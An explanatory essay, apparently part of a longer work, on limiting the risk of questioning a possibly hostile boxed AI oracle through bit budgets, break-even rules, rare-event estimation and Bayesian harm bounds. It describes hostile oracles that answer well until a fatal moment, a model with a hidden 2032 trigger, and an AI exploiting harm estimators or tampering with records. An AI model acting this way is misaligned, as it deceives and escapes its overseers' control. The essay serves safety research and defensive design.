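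The other correction is to exclude danger that exists whether or not anyone consults the oracle. In the worked case above, the baseline was 1% a month, so an R of 0.1% would rule out even one question. But most of that 1% might come from other people's projects, in which case it makes more sense for R to cover only the risk that asking adds. Let d be the chance, if a coin flip supplied the answers, of a catastrophe that would not have happened if nobody had asked. A hostile oracle can at most double d, so the budget is R/(2d). If d is 0.01% a month, the operators may ask five questions.

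### What the bits buy

Armstrong's 2019 contest shows how many bits a useful answer takes. One entry in *Contest* would split a plan for making a powerful AI safe into paragraphs and ask a low-bandwidth oracle which one most deserves another look. Researchers would then study that paragraph for a fixed time, perhaps three months, and reward the oracle according to their progress. (The entrant admitted that this rewards apparent insight, which may not be real.)

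Suppose the plan has 1,000 paragraphs. Choosing one takes about 10 bits. If the baseline risk is one in a million when the researchers pick a paragraph at random, a hostile oracle can raise it to at most one in a thousand. That single answer uses up the whole R of 0.1%, which would otherwise have allowed 500 separate yes-or-no answers.

The researchers could avoid most of the risk by asking for a less precise answer. Suppose re-reading takes a day per paragraph, and they ask only which block of paragraphs contains the problem. In the table, the baseline is assumed to be one in a million for every block size.

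| Bits of answer | Days of reading left | Highest risk, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

Each extra bit doubles the upper bound on the risk but saves only half the remaining work. The first bit saves 500 days, while the last three together save about a week and use most of the budget. A team willing to read for a month could stop at five bits and ask 31 such questions within the budget.

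In another entry, "Bug Finder", users ask the oracle for the most serious bug in a computer program. The oracle names a place in the code and one of four types of bug: off by one, buffer overflow, insecure cryptography or other. Experts then check that place for that type of bug. With 1,000 places, there are 4,000 possible answers, or about 12 bits. The same baseline could rise to 0.4%, four times the accepted risk.

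If the experts checked the place for all four types, the oracle would need to name only the place, which would save two bits. The entry also suggests using existing fault-finding software to reduce the oracle's "expected" bandwidth. If that software narrowed the search to 50 places, there would be 200 possible answers, or 7.6 bits, and the risk could rise to at most 0.02%. That limit holds only if the operators forbid the other 950 places. If they instead give the likely places shorter codes, the average answer gets shorter, but a hostile oracle can still name an unlikely place.

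Some entries that their writers labelled low-bandwidth allow answers that carry far more information than the label suggests. "Evacuation!" asks which neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster and accepts any combination of them. With 100 neighbourhoods, there are 2^100 possible answers, or 100 bits. An answer naming only the most endangered neighbourhood would carry 6.6 bits.

One proposal uses a single yes-or-no answer to predict earthquakes. The oracle says whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time, and a failure to reply counts as a no. A no earns nothing. A yes earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't, where p is a threshold the operators choose. If the oracle estimates the chance of an earthquake as s, the expected reward for a yes is s/p − 1, which is positive only when s exceeds p. With p at 10%, an oracle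 that maximizes its expected reward says yes whenever it estimates the chance at more than 10%. People can't change whether the earthquake happens, but their response to the answer can still do harm, through a needless evacuation or misplaced calm.

### When an answer is worth its risk

A budget limits the danger of asking but doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the oracle is hostile with probability q, and an honest answer would cut the window's risk by a fraction r. An honest oracle then leaves a risk of (1 − r)b, while a hostile one can at most double the risk to 2b. If the risk without asking is also b, asking lowers it on average when

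(1 − q)(1 − r)b + q × 2b < b,

which simplifies to

r > q / (1 − q).

Operators can use this break-even rule without knowing the baseline, because it cancels out. If the chance of hostility is 10%, an honest answer must remove at least 11% of the risk. If the chance is 25%, the answer must remove a third. At 50%, even an answer that removed all the risk would only break even.

The rule is often too strict because it assumes that a hostile oracle can double the risk. As shown earlier, a hostile oracle can add only as much risk as a perfectly informed, well-meaning one could remove. Suppose operators know that no answer could change the window's risk by more than 5%, and that an honest oracle would achieve the full 5% reduction. If there is a 10% chance that the oracle is hostile, asking cuts the risk by 0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 5%, or 4% on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile, even though 5% is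 below the 11% threshold. When an honest oracle would achieve the full possible reduction, asking is worthwhile whenever the oracle is more likely to be honest than hostile.

The rule can also be too lenient, because not asking may be safer than taking the answer from a coin flip. If not asking carries half the risk of the coin flip, and the AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, then asking is safer than not asking only if an honest answer removes more than two-thirds of the coin flip's risk.

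If k bits of answer bear on the same outcome, a hostile oracle can multiply the risk by 2^k, and the condition becomes

r > (2^k − 1) × q / (1 − q).

An answer can at best remove all of the risk, so in this worst case asking can lower the overall risk only if 2^k is less than 1/q. With a 10% chance of hostility, the limit is three joined yes-or-no answers, and with a 1% chance it is six. For the choice among 1,000 paragraphs, the chance of hostility would have to be below one in 1,000, even if an honest choice removed the entire danger. These thresholds count only reductions in the risk of the same catastrophe. A laboratory that wants a cure for a disease has to decide separately how much extra risk the cure would justify.

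Experience with an oracle will do little to lower q, because an oracle waiting for a moment when its answer is fatal can answer well the rest of the time. With a baseline of one in a million, even an oracle that causes a catastrophe whenever it can has at least a 99.9% chance of getting through 500 windows without one. Observing 500 windows without a catastrophe would lower q only from 10% to about 9.99%.

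### Estimating the baseline risk

Engineers usually estimate a small failure rate by running many trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − p)^N = 5%.

For large N, the solution is close to 3/N. Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. With an R of 0.1% and risks that add, the operators would need 6,000 clean trials for each question they wanted to ask.

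Nobody could run such trials for a catastrophe. In each one, someone would have to answer a real question with a coin flip, and people would have to act on the answer for a whole window. A failed trial would be an actual catastrophe, and with monthly windows, three million trials in sequence would take 250,000 years.

Testing the safeguards one at a time is more practical. Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards all fail, and each has passed 300 trials, which suggests a failure rate of at most about 1%. If they fail independently, multiplying the three limits gives a limit of one in a million on the risk of disaster, from 900 trials in total. But a hidden fault, such as one in a shared power supply, might disable all three together. The true risk could then be close to 1%, or 10,000 times higher.

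Uncertainty about b also shrinks the budget. Both formulas are proportional to b, so the operators should use its probability-weighted average rather than its most likely value. If they are 99% sure that b is one in a million but think there is a 1% chance that it is one in a hundred, the average is about 101 in a million, which reduces the budget for separate questions from 500 to four.

### Methods for estimating very rare events

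A newer field, low-probability estimation, tries to measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the task formally. Given inputs x drawn from a distribution D, a model M, and a test C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, the aim is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

efficiently. If this probability is far below 1/n, then n samples will almost always contain no bad outputs, so sampling can't distinguish one chance in 10^10 from one in 10^20.

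In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) described experiments on small language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next piece of text was a particular word, such as "tree". The researchers picked words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. They compared the estimates with the results of a billion runs.

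The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more common and then corrects the estimate for that choice. Suppose the event happens for one in ten of the chosen inputs, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times rarer in the original distribution than in the sample. The event's true probability is then one in a million. A method that split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined them did less well, but still beat ordinary sampling.

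*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand runs are enough to measure a 10% chance. The paper also proposes a family of scoring rules for such estimates, because underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. Operators who estimated b ten times too low when setting a query budget would ask 5,000 separate questions and accept a risk of up to 1% without knowing it. If they estimated it ten times too high, they would stop after 50.

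All these methods need a program that researchers can run repeatedly and a precise test for the bad event. An oracle's baseline risk depends on what people and institutions do after hearing a yes or a no, and nobody has an accurate simulation of that. The methods could help more with narrower questions, such as how often a trusted source produces a plan that a program can recognise as dangerous, or how often a model breaks a rule about its output.

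Even a narrow estimate can mislead if conditions change. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice the inconsistencies. He hopes that methods that examine a model's internal workings will find such triggers without a convincing forgery. He acknowledges that even a complete solution to the estimation problem would not settle how to define the catastrophe.

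### Bounds on harm calculated at run time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the danger of each action just before an AI takes it. The paper's "Bayesian oracle" is a system that predicts harm, not a boxed AI that may be hostile. It uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm, and updates the probability that each theory is correct as data arrive.

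The method works like a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows who is right, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk can't be lower than the correct member's. Always deferring to the most pessimistic member would forbid almost everything, so the method ignores theories that the evidence has made sufficiently implausible.

Their main result works as follows. Rank the theories from most to least probable given the data. Keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Let δ be an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and let π be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If

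α < δ × π,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any theory on the list.

This could supply a value for b. Suppose δ is 5% and π is one in 1,000, so α must be below one in 20,000. Three theories remain after the evidence is considered, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Under these theories, the risk of letting a coin answer a particular question is one in a million, two in a million and one in 1,000, respectively. The third theory easily qualifies for the list, so the cautious estimate of b is one in 1,000. If R is 0.1% and the questions are separate and of this kind, the query budget would be 500 under the most probable theory, nine under the average of all three weighted by probability, and zero under the cautious estimate.

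The 5% chance that the guarantee fails is also far larger than the 0.1% risk the operators had agreed to accept. Reducing it to 0.01% would require an α below one in ten million, which keeps even more far-fetched theories on the list. The operators would also have to know π, or at least a lower limit for it. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that the theories can be numbered (even if there are infinitely many), and that the system initially gave the true theory a probability above zero.

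Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one unchanging source. Once there is enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm never understates the true risk. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and they call the assumption of independent draws unrealistic.

The approach was tested in a simple game in which a program chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α near zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that averaged the theories' predictions.

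The game also shows why a limit on the risk of each action can't replace a budget. If a safeguard permits actions with a 10% risk of explosion and the program takes 25 of them, the chance of an explosion is 93%, even if the safeguard estimates every risk exactly.

To bound the risk from a hostile oracle, operators could estimate the risk of answers chosen by coin flip and then double it. They shouldn't assess the oracle's yes as they would an ordinary action, because the oracle may know facts that the risk estimate leaves out. It could say yes mainly when a yes is fatal, so its yes may be far more dangerous than a coin's.

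Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate the theories' probabilities efficiently and how to avoid grossly overstating the danger. A practical estimator would also be a machine-learning system with errors, which an AI might learn to exploit. The records of past harm are another weak point, because a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records.

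### Rules that keep the budget meaningful

Operators should write down the exact wording of every question before the oracle answers any of them. A reworded question counts as a new one. If later questions depend on earlier answers, operators must list every question they might ask. Seven questions in a fixed order require seven checks. If each question depends on all the earlier answers, a series of seven requires 127 checks, and a series of 20 requires more than a million.

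The oracle must not help write the list of questions. Several contest entrants wanted to ask it which questions to ask, but a commenter in *Contest* objected that a hostile AI could use its reply to make people easier to attack later, even if the reply did no harm.

All copies and users must share one count. If 50 teams each allow themselves 500 questions because each considers its own risk acceptable, they will ask 25,000 in total. With b at one in a million, a hostile oracle could raise the combined risk to about 5%. In his contest rules, Armstrong allowed one run per episode and asked entrants to justify any use of several oracles on the same problem.

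One entrant wanted to ask a series of oracles for advice on designing a computer processor and combine their answers, and thought this much safer than getting an equally long answer from one oracle. That may be true if each oracle cares only about its own reward. But the combined advice contains as many bits as the single long answer, so the operators should count bits for each decision as well as for each machine.

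With enough answers, even a tiny risk per answer becomes serious. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* warns that heavy use can turn improbable events into "eventual certainties". If a service gives a billion separate answers a year, each with a baseline risk of one in a billion, the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 63% if coin flips determine the answers and up to 86% if a hostile oracle chooses them.

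Nobody should extend the budget on the oracle's advice. One contest entrant proposed asking the oracle for the smallest number of bits with which it could seriously harm humanity if it were malevolent. The entrant hoped to use the answer as a safe limit on the length of answers, but a malevolent oracle would give a number that was far too high. "Is it safe to ask another 500 questions?" has the same problem. The answer takes only one bit, but a hostile oracle would say yes, and acting on that answer would double the accepted risk to 0.2%. If the operators want a new budget, people who haven't read the oracle's answers should decide on it, using their own estimate of the baseline.

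The operators also need to fix a stopping rule before the first question. The series should end when they reach the limit, or when the box outputs anything other than a permitted answer, because that shows it is not working as planned. New evidence about b may also end the series early. Suppose the operators have asked 200 of their 500 questions when they learn that the baseline is four in a million instead of one in a million. They have already accepted a risk of up to 0.16%, which is over their limit, so they must stop at once.

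Ending the series at the first yes can allow more questions when the risks multiply. Seven questions then have eight possible transcripts instead of 128, because the first yes can come at any of the seven questions or not at all. With n questions there are n + 1 transcripts, so a hostile oracle can raise the risk to at most n + 1 times that of a transcript drawn at random. If the random draw carries a risk of one in a million per window, the budget rises from seven questions to 31. The rule suits a search through a list of suspected faults, where people don't need to continue once the oracle has pointed to one. An automatic system should enforce it, because the operators will be tempted to ask a follow-up question about the fault.

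Answers that people are still using remain a risk after the series of questions ends. If people use the oracle's advice to design a machine and run it for ten years, the baseline has to cover all ten years, even if they asked their last question in the first week.
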